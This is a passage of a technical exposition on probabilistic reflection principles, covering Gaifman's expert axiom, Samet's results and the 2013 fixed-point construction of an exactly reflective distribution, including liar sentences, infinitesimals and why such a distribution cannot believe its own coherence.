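for every event A, every closed interval I and every C that combines finitely many statements of the same kind about the expert's probabilities, as long as the condition has positive probability. In a finite model, finitely many such statements are enough to single out a whole row. So the axiom amounts to the stronger condition that Spohn prefers: given that the expert's row is q, one's own probability for any A is q(A).

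Samet illustrates the same requirement with a question to an agent called John. If next month John will assign a probability of at least 0.3 to Clinton completing a full term and at least 0.8 to Saddam Hussein still being in power in 2010, does he agree with both bounds now? Samet shows that the requirement for two events at a time is as strong as the requirement for any number, but the requirement for one event at a time is weaker.

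The axiom requires a distribution to keep the expert's probability when it also conditions on further facts about the expert, but not when it conditions on other facts. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* works through a case from Wallmann and Hawthorne in which the expert is objective chance. Maria knows that two fair dice have a 1/6 chance of totalling seven. John promises to buy her dinner if and only if they do. Suppose she had given dinner a probability of 0.1, independently of the dice. The promise leaves only two possibilities, "seven and dinner", with weight 1/6 × 0.1, and "neither", with weight 5/6 × 0.9, so her probability for seven falls to about 0.02. It would have stayed at 1/6 only if she had given dinner a probability of 0.5. A distribution that satisfies the axiom may therefore fail a test that conditions on the expert's probabilities plus a fact that isn't about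 the expert.

### Gaifman's theorem

Gaifman's Theorem 2 states that, once we delete the worlds with zero prior weight, a finite model satisfies axiom (VI) if and only if P is stationary and K is idempotent. Two worlds are in the same *cell* if they have the same row of K. An equivalent condition for the axiom is that each row puts all its weight on its own cell and P is a mixture of the rows.

The axiom forces this structure. Let q be a row with cell C. By the axiom, P(A ∣ C) = q(A) for every event A. Setting A = C gives q(C) = P(C ∣ C) = 1, so each row assigns probability 1 to its own cell. By the law of total probability, P is the mixture of the rows, each weighted by the prior probability of its cell.

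The converse follows as in Spohn's derivation of the conditional principle. If P is a mixture of rows that each assign probability 1 to their own cell, only one row contributes probability to a given cell, so conditioning P on that cell gives the expert's row there.

It remains to connect the cells with the matrix test. If every row is certain of its own cell, squaring the kernel changes nothing, because each row is then averaging over worlds that all have that same row. The prior is also stationary. The other direction is less obvious. Assume that P is stationary and K is idempotent, and fix an event A. Draw a world x from P, draw a second world y from row x, and compare the expert's probabilities f(x) = K(x, A) and f(y) = K(y, A). Two facts settle the matter:

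- By stationarity, y has the same distribution as x, so f(y)² and f(x)² have the same average.
- By idempotence, the average of f(y) once x is fixed is f(x), so f(x)f(y) also has the same average as f(x)².

The average of (f(y) − f(x))² is the average of f(y)², minus twice the average of f(x)f(y), plus the average of f(x)². The total is zero, so row x gives positive weight only to worlds where the expert's probability for A is the same as in x. This holds for every A, so those worlds have the same row as x and belong to its cell.

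Samet (2000), in *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities*, uses ergodic theory, the general theory of the long-run behaviour of such processes, to prove a related equivalence for infinite spaces. He remarks that Gaifman had omitted that part of the proof.

The clause about deleting worlds is needed. In a three-world kernel from the same paper, the rows for worlds 1 and 2 are both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the row for world 3 is (1, 0, 0). With the prior (0.5, 0.5, 0), the axiom holds because world 3 has probability 0. But squaring the full kernel turns its last row into (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the kernel is not idempotent, and a program that tests the full table would reject a model that satisfies the axiom.

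The theorem applies to learning when the expert is one's later self. On the usual account, a Bayesian agent becomes certain of some facts and conditions on them. Samet assumes nothing about how she learns, only that her prior agrees with her later probabilities when conditioned on them. It follows that her later self is certain of her own probabilities, and that her new opinions are her old ones conditioned on the event that she now has these opinions. Patrick Maher had concluded in 1993 that a change of opinion can satisfy Reflection even if it does not amount to conditioning on any proposition. Samet takes the theorem to mean that this conclusion needs restricting.

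### A recipe and a worked case

The theorem also gives a recipe for building a model that satisfies the axiom:

1. Divide the worlds into cells.
2. For each cell, choose a distribution that puts all its weight on that cell. Different cells then automatically have different distributions.
3. Enter this distribution as the expert's row for every world in the cell.
4. Choose non-negative weights for the cells that add up to 1, and let P be the mixture of the cells' distributions with those weights.

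Take four worlds with cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the distributions (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8), and equal weights:

| Actual world | Expert's row | Prior weight | Expert's probability for A = {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.2 |

The prior probability of A is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, and the expected value of the expert's probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. The conditional test also succeeds:

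P(A ∣ **Q**(A) = 0.7) = 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, and P(A ∣ **Q**(A) = 0.2) = 0.10/0.5 = 0.2.

*Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* builds a model of a coin toss in the same way. The coin may be two-headed, two-tailed, fair, or have a 0.4 chance of heads, and the agent gives each type a probability of 0.25. Each type has its own cell, and the row for that cell is the coin's chance distribution. The agent's probability for heads is 0.475. Given only that the chance of heads is below 0.5, it drops to 0.2, the average of 0 and 0.4.

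Now suppose the kernel in the four-world model is meant to describe P's own probabilities, so that the row in each world is what **P** is there. Exact reflection then fails. Since P(A) is 0.45, reflection requires P to put all its weight on worlds where **P**(A) is between 0.4 and 0.5, but P puts all its weight on worlds where **P**(A) is either 0.7 or 0.2.

With finitely many worlds, exact reflection holds only if every world with positive weight has P itself as its row. This is the recipe with a single cell, and it means that P assigns probability 1 to the true values of its own probabilities.

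Neither kind of model can contain a liar sentence such as G. Each row assigns probability 1 to its own cell, and therefore to the actual values of its own probabilities, so it can't consistently assign any probability to G. A finite table of ordinary numbers can't include the tiny deviations from 0.3 that make exact reflection possible over a full language.

### Requiring the expectation principle in every world

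So far only the prior has had to match the average row. If the kernel describes an agent's own probabilities, one might also require this of her probabilities in each world. Her probability for A in world x would then have to equal the average of the probabilities for A she might have, weighted by her probabilities in x. For the whole table, this condition is K² = K.

Samet (1997), in *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, works out which finite models satisfy it. Each row has to be a stationary distribution of the kernel. In Markov chain theory, the stationary distributions of a finite kernel are the mixtures of certain basic ones, one for each cell. A cell is a set of worlds that the process never leaves once it enters, and within which it can get from any world to any other. Any worlds outside the cells have rows that are mixtures of the cells' distributions and give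 no weight to worlds outside the cells.

We can add such a leftover world to the four-world model as world 5, with the row (0.35, 0.15, 0.10, 0.40, 0). An agent in world 5 gives A a probability of 0.45 but is certain that her probability for A is either 0.7 or 0.2. She is also certain that she is certain of the value, whichever it is. She is wrong on both points, because her probability is 0.45 and she is certain that it is not.

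Samet shows that the averaging condition is close to assuming that people know their own opinions for sure, although philosophers such as Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey had treated it as a way to avoid that assumption. If the condition holds in every world, the agent may not know her own probabilities, but she must be certain that she knows them. In this setting the condition is also equivalent to Miller's principle for one event at a time, if that principle holds in every world. This does not apply to the three-world kernel, because only its uniform prior, and not its individual rows, satisfies Miller's principle.

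The two-world liar model satisfies the expectation principle for its prior, but no finite model that contains a liar can satisfy the principle in every world. Such a model always has at least one cell, and a liar has no consistent truth value in that cell.

### What averaging does to each principle

Let P₁ and P₂ be distributions over the same worlds, and let P be their mixture wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂, where 0 < w < 1. The kernel stays fixed.

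| Principle | Condition on P | If P₁ and P₂ both satisfy it, does P? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation reflection | PK = P | Yes |
| Conditional reflection, whole row | P(A and the row is q) = q(A) × P(the row is q) | Yes |
| Exact reflection | All weight on worlds where the row is P | Only if P₁ = P₂ |

The expectation condition is *linear*, meaning that each side for the mixture is the weighted average of the same side for P₁ and P₂. If P₁K = P₁ and P₂K = P₂, then

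PK = wP₁K + (1 − w)P₂K = wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂ = P.

Conditional reflection involves a ratio, but multiplying through by the denominator gives the form in the table, which is linear in P because the row q is fixed. Averaging two distributions therefore again averages both sides of the equation. If P₁ gives the row q no weight, both sides are zero for P₁ and the equation still holds.

The kernel has to stay fixed when priors are mixed. For example, the forecaster's kernel has the prior (2/3, 1/3), and the contrary expert's kernel has the prior (1/2, 1/2). Averaging both the priors and the kernels with equal weights gives world 1 a prior probability of 0.583, but an expected probability of only 0.553 under the averaged kernel. To combine the two experts without this mismatch, one can make two copies of every world, one for each expert, and give each copy its own expert's row. The combined kernel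 is then fixed, and any mixture of the two priors is stationary.

For a theory in a formal language, the completions serve as the worlds. Each completion settles the values of **P** or **E**, so shifting weight among completions does not change the kernel, and the linear argument still applies. A mixture satisfies expectation reflection even when its components violate it in opposite directions, provided that the violations cancel, and constructions over a theory use this fact.

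Exact reflection behaves differently because its condition uses P both to weight the worlds and to set the value that **P** should have. In the four-world model, (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8) are both exactly reflective, since each assigns probability 1 to a cell where the row is that same distribution. Averaging them changes P(A) to 0.45 but doesn't change the rows. In general, if P is a mixture of P₁ and P₂, and they disagree about A, then P(A) lies strictly between their two values, so some open interval around P(A) contains neither value. Exact reflection requires P to assign probability 1 to **P**(A) being in this interval, but P₁ and P₂ both assign that probability 0, so P does too and is not exactly reflective. The mixture is still exact on events where P₁ and P₂ agree.

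Gaifman's theorem therefore means that, for a fixed kernel, the distributions that satisfy axiom (VI) are precisely the mixtures of exactly reflective ones. Averaging different exactly reflective distributions gives one that satisfies conditional reflection but is not exactly reflective.

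## Constructing an exactly reflective distribution by a fixed point

No finite table of worlds can satisfy exact reflection if the language contains a liar sentence. The 2013 draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proves that a distribution over infinitely many completions can satisfy it. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the four spent a week at the MIRI workshop proving that successive versions of the idea would fail. A promising version emerged a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

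### What the theorem states

Let T be a consistent theory in a language L, with enough mathematics to code sentences and to talk about real numbers. Let L′ be the language L with the symbol **P** added. The only thing T says about **P** is that it assigns every code a number between 0 and 1. Then some coherent distribution P over T, defined on all the sentences of L′, satisfies the following for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational a and b:

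if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Benja Fallenstein pointed out in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that an early version of this statement was trivial because it misprinted L′ as L.

MIRI announced the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem and as seemingly the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The first description is fairer, because Tarski ruled out a formula that matches truth, whereas the symbol **P** matches a probability distribution, and only up to tiny errors. The theorem also doesn't define **P** by a formula of L, and one commenter objected that P might therefore belong to a metalanguage. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses the separate problem of finding a distribution that reflects its own defining formula.

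### Kakutani's theorem in one dimension

The proof needs a distribution that assigns probability 1 to **P** behaving like the distribution itself, but it first defines this relation between two distributions that may differ. For any distribution P, let R(P) be the set of all sentences a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b for which a < P(φ) < b is true. A distribution Q *reflects* P if Q assigns probability 1 to every sentence in R(P). Q may still assign other sentences different probabilities than P does. For example, if P(A) = 0.3, then Q must assign probability 1 to **P**(⌜A⌝) being within any given margin of 0.3, but it can also assign probability 1 to A. An exactly reflective distribution is one that reflects itself.

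Consider what this relation does to a single sentence, the liar λ with threshold 1/2:

λ ⇔ **P**(⌜λ⌝) < 1/2.

| P(λ) | What R(P) implies about **P**(⌜λ⌝) | Possible values of Q(λ) if Q reflects P |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | It is below 1/2 | Only 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | It is within 1/n of 1/2, for every n | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | It is above 1/2 | Only 0 |

In the middle row, R(P) leaves open whether the value is below 1/2. Some Q that reflects P assigns probability 1 to the value being below 1/2, another assigns this probability 0, and mixtures of the two give λ every probability in between.

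If we plot the possible values of Q(λ) against P(λ), we get a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at P(λ) = 1/2, and then a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal Q(λ) = P(λ) crosses this graph only on the vertical part, at height 1/2. So an exactly reflective distribution must assign λ probability 1/2.

Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941 guarantees such a crossing in any number of dimensions. It concerns a rule F that assigns to each point x of a space S a set F(x) of points of S, and it has four conditions:

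1. S is non-empty, convex (it contains every mixture of its points) and compact (every sequence in S has a subsequence that converges to a point of S).
2. F(x) is non-empty for every x.
3. F(x) is convex for every x.
4. The graph of F is closed. If xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x).

The theorem then says that some point x is in its own set F(x).

The liar sentence λ shows why conditions 3 and 4 are needed. If we allowed only single completions and no mixtures, the only options at P(λ) = 1/2 would be Q(λ) = 0 and Q(λ) = 1. Condition 3 would fail, and the graph would jump across the diagonal without meeting it. If instead Q had to be certain that **P**(⌜λ⌝) is exactly 1/2, the only option at P(λ) = 1/2 would be Q(λ) = 0. The graph would then have a gap in place of its vertical part, so condition 4 would fail and the graph would again not meet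 the diagonal.

### Checking the conditions for the whole language

For the full theorem, S is the set of all coherent distributions over T in the language L′, and F(P) is the set of all Q that reflect P. A point of S is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence. Kakutani proved his theorem for finitely many dimensions, so the proof needs the extension to infinitely many dimensions, which Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg published in 1952. A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives a textbook reference for the required version.

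S is non-empty because any completion of T in L′ is a coherent distribution, and it is convex because mixtures of coherent distributions are coherent. It is also compact, where a sequence of distributions converges if its probabilities for each sentence converge. Given any sequence in S, we can pick a subsequence that converges on the first sentence of L′, then a subsequence of that one which also converges on the second, and so on. Taking the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on gives a sequence that converges on every sentence. Its limit is coherent because each coherence rule is an equation between a few probabilities, and these equations still hold in the limit.

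F(P) is non-empty if T is consistent with the list R(P). The direct way to show consistency is to take a model of T with ordinary numbers and interpret **P** as P. Every sentence in R(P) is then true, so T and R(P) have a common completion, which is a distribution that reflects P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes this step as the distribution providing its own model.

If T has no such model, we can still rule out a contradiction. A proof of one would use only finitely many sentences from R(P), and these mention only finitely many φ. For each such φ, the intervals in these sentences all contain P(φ), so they share some rational number between 0 and 1. Let **P** take that value at ⌜φ⌝, and let it be 0 at all other codes. The sentences are then true in any model of T, so they cannot lead to a contradiction.

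The finite argument also deals with a gap that Fallenstein noticed. ZFC has an axiom scheme under which the members of a set that meet a given condition also form a set. If T is ZFC in the language L, the condition cannot contain **P**, so T does not guarantee that the sentences in a given set with probability above 1/2 form a set. We can extend the scheme to conditions containing **P** and keep the theorem, because a **P** with finitely many listed values and 0 elsewhere is definable in L. Replacing **P** by its definition turns each new axiom into an old one.

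Additional axioms about **P** can make the step fail. Christiano's example, from an attempt to build a probabilistic set theory, is an axiom that posits a set S such that the probability of "x is in S" always equals the probability of "x is not in x". Substituting S for x forces the probability of "S is in S" to be 1/2. Most coherent distributions give this sentence some other probability, so no distribution over the enlarged theory can reflect them.

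F(P) is convex because if Q₁ and Q₂ both give a sentence probability 1, so does any mixture of them. Mixing two exactly reflective distributions still destroys exact reflection, because they each reflect a different distribution, whereas Q₁ and Q₂ both reflect the same fixed P.

It remains to show that the graph is closed. Suppose Pₙ converges to P, Qₙ converges to Q, and each Qₙ reflects Pₙ. Take any sentence in R(P), say a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b. Since P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. For those n, Qₙ gives the sentence probability 1 because it reflects Pₙ. Since Qₙ converges to Q, Q also gives the sentence probability 1. Hence Q reflects P. Fallenstein suggested writing the step this way in the comments, and Christiano adopted the suggestion.

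All four conditions hold, so some P reflects itself, which makes it exactly reflective.

### The probability of the liar

Since exact reflection forces P(λ) to be 1/2, it also fixes several of P's opinions about itself:

| Statement | Its probability under P |
|---|---|
| 0.499 < **P**(⌜λ⌝) < 0.501 | 1 |
| **P**(⌜λ⌝) < 0.499 | 0 |
| **P**(⌜λ⌝) < 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **P**(⌜λ⌝) ≥ 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third row follows because λ is equivalent to the statement in that row. The first row would still hold with any other positive rational in place of 0.001, so any shortfall below 1/2 is smaller than every positive rational, as it was for the liar with threshold 0.3.

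If we read **P** as P, someone who knows P from outside can see that λ is false, since P(λ) is 1/2, which is not below 1/2. This conclusion is not available within P, because P leaves open whether **P**(λ) is infinitesimally below 1/2. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an everyday case with the same structure. Alice's insecure boss will promote her exactly if she is less than 50% confident that he will, and she cannot hide her confidence. If Alice were exactly reflective, she would be 50% confident and would not get the promotion, but she would not know whether her confidence was slightly below the threshold.

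The principle does not always determine a sentence's probability. In another of Campbell-Moore's cases, you will manage a handstand if and only if you are at least 50% confident that you will. Let H be a sentence with H ⇔ **P**(⌜H⌝) ≥ 1/2. If P(H) is above 1/2, reflection makes it 1, and if P(H) is below 1/2, reflection makes it 0. If P(H) is exactly 1/2, it can stay there. So 0, 1/2 and 1 all satisfy the principle for H, and each occurs in some exactly reflective distribution over the whole language. The proof for 1 applies Kakutani's theorem to the distributions that give H probability 1. Any distribution that reflects one of these also gives H probability 1, so the argument stays within this smaller space. The same argument works for 0. For 1/2, the proof keeps only those Q that give H probability 1/2, some of which can be obtained by mixing.

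So the theorem guarantees that at least one exactly reflective distribution exists, but it does not specify a particular one. Getting particular probabilities for sentences like H requires adding them as further conditions and checking that the fixed-point argument still works.

### Why the intervals have to be open

If the intervals were closed, λ would have no consistent probability, because an interval that starts at the threshold would make P certain that λ is false. The same reasoning applies to the liar with threshold 0.3.

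With closed intervals, the proof fails because the graph is no longer closed. Let Pₙ give λ probability 1/2 − 1/n. Then every Qₙ that reflects Pₙ gives probability 1 to **P**(⌜λ⌝) < 1/2, and so does any limit Q. But the limit P gives λ probability exactly 1/2, which belongs to the closed interval from 1/2 to 1, so Q would have to give probability 1 to **P**(⌜λ⌝) ≥ 1/2 to reflect P. Open intervals avoid this problem because any open interval containing the limit probability also contains the late terms of the sequence.

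Campbell-Moore proves the same conflict for a principle she calls introspection. It requires an agent whose probability for φ is at least r to be certain that it is at least r, and an agent whose probability is below r to be certain that it is below r. She classes the 2013 theorem as showing that coherence is compatible with an approximate version of introspection, and she reports several other responses to the conflict:

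- Michael Caie gives up the requirement that the agent's probabilities be coherent.
- Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that an agent in Alice's position should not believe that her promotion depends on her confidence in this way. This does not help with λ, because arithmetic proves the equivalence.
- Campbell-Moore keeps exact thresholds but restates introspection with a truth predicate. The agent has to be certain that her probability is at least r only if the statement that it is at least r counts as true, in a theory of truth that exempts the paradoxical cases.

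Open intervals let someone construct a distribution without changing classical logic or ordinary probability theory. The drawback is that P's description of its own probabilities contains an error, though one smaller than any positive rational number. Christiano accepted this, saying that he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers when he writes code either.

### Whether a one-way principle says enough

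Exact reflection runs in one direction, from a fact about P to a certainty about **P**. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Abram Demski compared it to theories of truth that keep only half of Tarski's condition. Such a theory may require every sentence that holds to count as true without requiring every sentence that counts as true to hold, so too many sentences can count as true. Demski asked whether a distribution could satisfy exact reflection trivially by giving probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b.

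A coherent P cannot assign probability 1 both to **P**(⌜φ⌝) < 0.4 and to **P**(⌜φ⌝) > 0.6, because **P**(⌜φ⌝) has just one value in each completion. If P assigns probability 1 to an interval containing the true value, P(φ), it must assign probability 0 to every interval that does not overlap with it.

The same reasoning yields a principle in the other direction:

if P(a ≤ **P**(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

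To prove it by contrapositive, suppose that P(φ) is less than a. By exact reflection, P assigns probability 1 to **P**(⌜φ⌝) < a, so it assigns probability 0 to **P**(⌜φ⌝) being in the closed interval from a to b. The case where P(φ) is greater than b is similar. The statement is stronger than it looks, because it applies even when P assigns the interval a probability below 1. If P assigns any positive probability to **P**(⌜φ⌝) being between 0.2 and 0.3, then P(φ) is between 0.2 and 0.3. Demski found this the strangest part of the result.

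The converse uses closed intervals and the original principle uses open ones. Demski first proposed a converse with open intervals, which would have made the two match:

if P(a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1, then a < P(φ) < b.

Christiano replied that the argument leaves out the endpoints. A sentence that another commenter used for a different purpose shows that the endpoints are a real exception. Let Z be a sentence with

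Z ⇔ **P**(⌜Z⌝) = 0.

If P(Z) were positive, P would assign probability 1 to **P**(⌜Z⌝) being above some positive fraction. It would then assign probability 1 to Z being false, so P(Z) would be 0, which is a contradiction. Hence P(Z) = 0. P therefore assigns probability 1 to Z being false, and so to **P**(⌜Z⌝) not being 0. This means P assigns probability 1 to **P**(⌜Z⌝) lying strictly between 0 and 1, even though P(Z) is 0.

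This answers another complaint in the thread, that a one-way principle might be weaker than necessary, since nobody had ruled out a stronger one. An exactly reflective distribution cannot satisfy the open converse. As Christiano put it, the distribution accepts slightly too many statements with > and slightly too few with ≥, which makes the two halves compatible.

### Non-standard numbers

With probability 1, a completion of an exactly reflective distribution P gives **P**(⌜Z⌝) an *infinitesimal* value, which is a positive value smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. No ordinary real number has this property. The value is infinitesimal because P assigns probability 1 to the statement that **P**(⌜Z⌝) is greater than 0 and, since P(Z) = 0, also assigns probability 1 to the statement that **P**(⌜Z⌝) is less than 1/n, for each such n.

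There must also be non-standard whole numbers, which are larger than every number we could reach by counting. T proves that for any positive real number there is a whole number n such that 1/n is smaller, and when the real number is **P**(⌜Z⌝), n must be non-standard. Such numbers cause no inconsistency, since no single sentence of T expresses that every whole number can be reached by counting.

Because of non-standard numbers, P lacks a natural form of additivity. Campbell-Moore calls a distribution N-additive if, for every property, the probability that some whole number has it is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of 0, 1, …, n has it. We would expect this of a distribution over ways the ordinary numbers could be. P fails this condition for the property of k that 1/(k + 1) is less than **P**(⌜Z⌝). It gives probability 1 to the statement that some number has this property,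 but probability 0 to every statement that one of 0, 1, …, n has it. So no exactly reflective distribution over such a theory is N-additive, even if the theory is only about arithmetic and the real numbers.

Every number between 0 and 1 in a non-standard model has a *standard part*, the one ordinary real number infinitely close to it. Under exact reflection, the standard part of **P**(⌜φ⌝) is P(φ) with probability 1. Fallenstein pictured this as an agent computing better and better approximations P₁, P₂, P₃, … to its final probabilities, where **P** stands for the whole sequence and P for its limit. An infinitesimal corresponds to a sequence such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, which is never 0 but has the limit 0. Fallenstein called this picture handwavy because it needs a rule for deciding which statements hold of a whole sequence, and such rules can only be proved to exist non-constructively.

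The liar sentences also force P to spread its weight very thinly. λ divides the completions into two groups with weight 1/2 each. Using the diagonal lemma again, we can divide the first group with a sentence λ₂ such that

λ₂ ⇔ (λ and **P**(⌜λ₂⌝) < 1/4).

If P(λ₂) were below 1/4, P would assign probability 1 to the second clause, so P(λ₂) would equal P(λ), which is 1/2. If P(λ₂) were above 1/4, P would assign probability 0 to the second clause, so P(λ₂) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(λ₂) = 1/4, and λ₂ splits the group in half. We can split the other group in the same way and then split the four quarters. After n rounds, every group has weight 1/2ⁿ. A single completion belongs to one group in each round, so its weight is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n and must therefore be zero.

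A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave essentially this argument in answer to Christiano's question whether any model could have positive probability. The easiest way to build a coherent distribution is to add the desired properties as axioms and take a completion, but the argument shows that this can't produce a reflective one. The proof uses completions to show that every P has some Q that reflects it, but no completion or mixture of finitely many completions reflects itself.

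### Single instances and the general statement

The sentences in R(P) do not imply the inner principle, the general statement about **P** that covers all codes and all intervals at once.

For a sentence φ with a < P(φ) < b, the general statement would require that if a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b, then **P** gives the statement "a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b" a probability of exactly 1. P does give that statement probability 1, but R(P) only implies that its probability according to **P** lies between 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n for every n. This allows a probability infinitesimally less than 1.

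The gap is more than an oversight in the proof. According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, no coherent distribution that satisfies the outer principle can give positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the inner principle.

### Existence without a method of computation

Two separate obstacles stand in the way of calculating P(φ), and removing one would leave the other.

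Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to reach it. Repeatedly replacing a distribution by one that reflects it does not work. If the first distribution gives λ probability 0.3, the second gives it 1, the third gives it 0, and the sequence keeps alternating between 1 and 0 without approaching 1/2.

Coherence is the other obstacle, and it would remain even without a reflection principle. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* sketches the reason. If a program could calculate P(φ) to any accuracy, we could run it on any sentence φ until its estimate excluded either 0 or 1. The estimate would exclude 0 for every theorem of T and 1 for every sentence that T refutes, so the program would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do this for a theory that includes arithmetic.

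A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* asked whether the distribution would become computable if it only had to be nearly certain of the sentences in R(P). The reply was that a different requirement would have to be relaxed. No program that always gives an answer can assign more than 1/2 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and less than 1/2 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes, so a computable distribution would have to be wrong or undecided about some theorems.

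## Why an exactly reflective distribution cannot believe that it is one

For exact reflection, the inner principle is the sentence

for every sentence φ and all rational a and b, if a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b, then **P**(⌜a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b⌝) = 1.

Let S be the sentence "**P** is coherent over T and satisfies the inner principle". If P is exactly reflective and we read **P** as P, then S is true. But every coherent, exactly reflective distribution assigns S probability 0, so it is certain that an accurate description of itself is false.

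### The proof

The proof uses a liar sentence with threshold 1:

G ⇔ **P**(⌜G⌝) < 1.

Suppose that P is coherent and exactly reflective, and that P(S) = ε for some positive ε.

1. Take any completion that contains S, and suppose it also contains **P**(⌜G⌝) < 1. Since **P** has no negative values, **P**(⌜G⌝) then lies strictly between −1 and 1. By the inner principle, **P** assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. T proves that this statement is equivalent to G, so by coherence **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1, which is a contradiction. Every completion that contains S therefore contains **P**(⌜G⌝) = 1.
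2. G is false in all these completions. Their combined weight is ε, so P(G) is at most 1 − ε.
3. Choose a rational number c between 1 − ε and 1. Since P(G) lies between −1 and c, exact reflection requires P to assign probability 1 to **P**(⌜G⌝) being below c, and hence below 1.
4. By step 1, however, P puts weight ε on completions where **P**(⌜G⌝) is exactly 1. This contradicts step 3, so ε cannot be positive.

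Step 3 depends on exact reflection. Expectation reflection constrains only an average, and a distribution can satisfy its outer principle and also assign probability 1 to its inner one.

The argument uses the inner principle only for G and the interval from −1 to 1. G mirrors the earlier sentence Z, which holds exactly when **P**(⌜Z⌝) is 0. By the same reasoning, an exactly reflective P assigns probability 1 both to G and to the claim that **P**(⌜G⌝) is infinitesimally below 1.

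If **P** is coherent, it gives the statement "**P**(⌜G⌝) lies between −1 and 1" the same probability as G. That probability is infinitesimally below 1, but the inner principle requires it to be exactly 1. **P** therefore rejects the inner principle because of the same infinitesimal errors that allow it to be exactly reflective.

### What is possible separately

Suppose that T has a model with ordinary numbers. Then each half of the combination is possible without the other:

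| Outer principle | Probability of the inner statement | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| P is exactly reflective | P assigns 1 to "**P** is coherent over T" | Yes |
| P is not exactly reflective | P assigns 1 to S | Yes |
| P is exactly reflective | P assigns S a positive probability | No |

For the first row, we add "**P** is coherent over T" to T as an axiom and repeat the fixed-point proof. In that proof we interpret **P** as P, and P is coherent over T, so the new axiom is also true.

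The second row is the earlier case of a distribution that assigns probability 1 to **P** behaving exactly like some other, reflective distribution H. If we interpret **P** as H in the model with ordinary numbers, **P**(⌜G⌝) is 1 and G is false. A distribution P that puts all its weight on the resulting completion therefore assigns probability 0 to G and probability 1 to the statement that **P**(⌜G⌝) is 1, which is the largest possible error about its own probabilities.

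The third row rules out strengthening a reflective distribution by conditioning on S, because that would mean dividing by P(S), which is 0. If P(S) were positive, however small, conditioning on S would give a distribution that is certain of S, and one could perhaps repeat the process to gain more reflective power.

### Allowing an error in the inner principle

A weaker inner principle might avoid the contradiction. One proposal fixes a small rational error ε and widens the interval on the right-hand side:

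if a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b, then **P**(⌜a − ε < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b + ε⌝) = 1.

The proof fails for the weaker principle. If **P**(⌜G⌝) were below 1 − ε, the principle would require "**P**(⌜G⌝) < 1", and therefore G, to have probability 1, a contradiction. This shows only that **P**(⌜G⌝) is at least 1 − ε, which a value infinitesimally below 1 satisfies. But the failure of one proof does not establish that some distribution can believe the weaker principle.

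If we also replace "= 1" on the right by "> 1 − ε", we can prove that an exactly reflective P assigns probability 1 to every single instance of the principle. Fix φ, a and b:

1. If P gives a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b probability 0, the instance holds with probability 1 because its condition fails with probability 1.
2. Otherwise, by the converse of exact reflection, P(φ) lies in the closed interval from a to b. So it lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε.
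3. By exact reflection, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that **P**(⌜φ⌝) lies between a − ε and b + ε.
4. Call that statement E. Since P(E) = 1, which is greater than 1 − ε, a second use of exact reflection gives **P**(⌜E⌝) > 1 − ε probability 1. This is the right-hand side of the instance.

The extra ε around the interval matters in step 2, because P(φ) may be equal to a or b.

P can assign probability 1 to every instance of the general principle without assigning probability 1 to the principle itself. For example, P assigns probability 1 to **P**(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n for each ordinary n, but it assigns probability 0 to the statement that this holds for all n, since then **P**(⌜G⌝) would be 1. In a completion with non-standard numbers, a principle about all codes also applies to non-standard codes, which the four steps above do not cover.

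Christiano sketched an argument that the general principle is impossible if ε is small and the same for every sentence. It builds a version of the liar paradox from a Lipschitz function that has no approximate fixed point. A function is *Lipschitz* if changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. It has no *approximate fixed point* if it moves every input by at least some fixed positive distance. Roughly, one would write sentences whose probabilities have to be close to the values that the function computes from those same probabilities. If a distribution satisfied the principle with a small enough uniform ε, these probabilities would be an approximate fixed point, which the function does not have.

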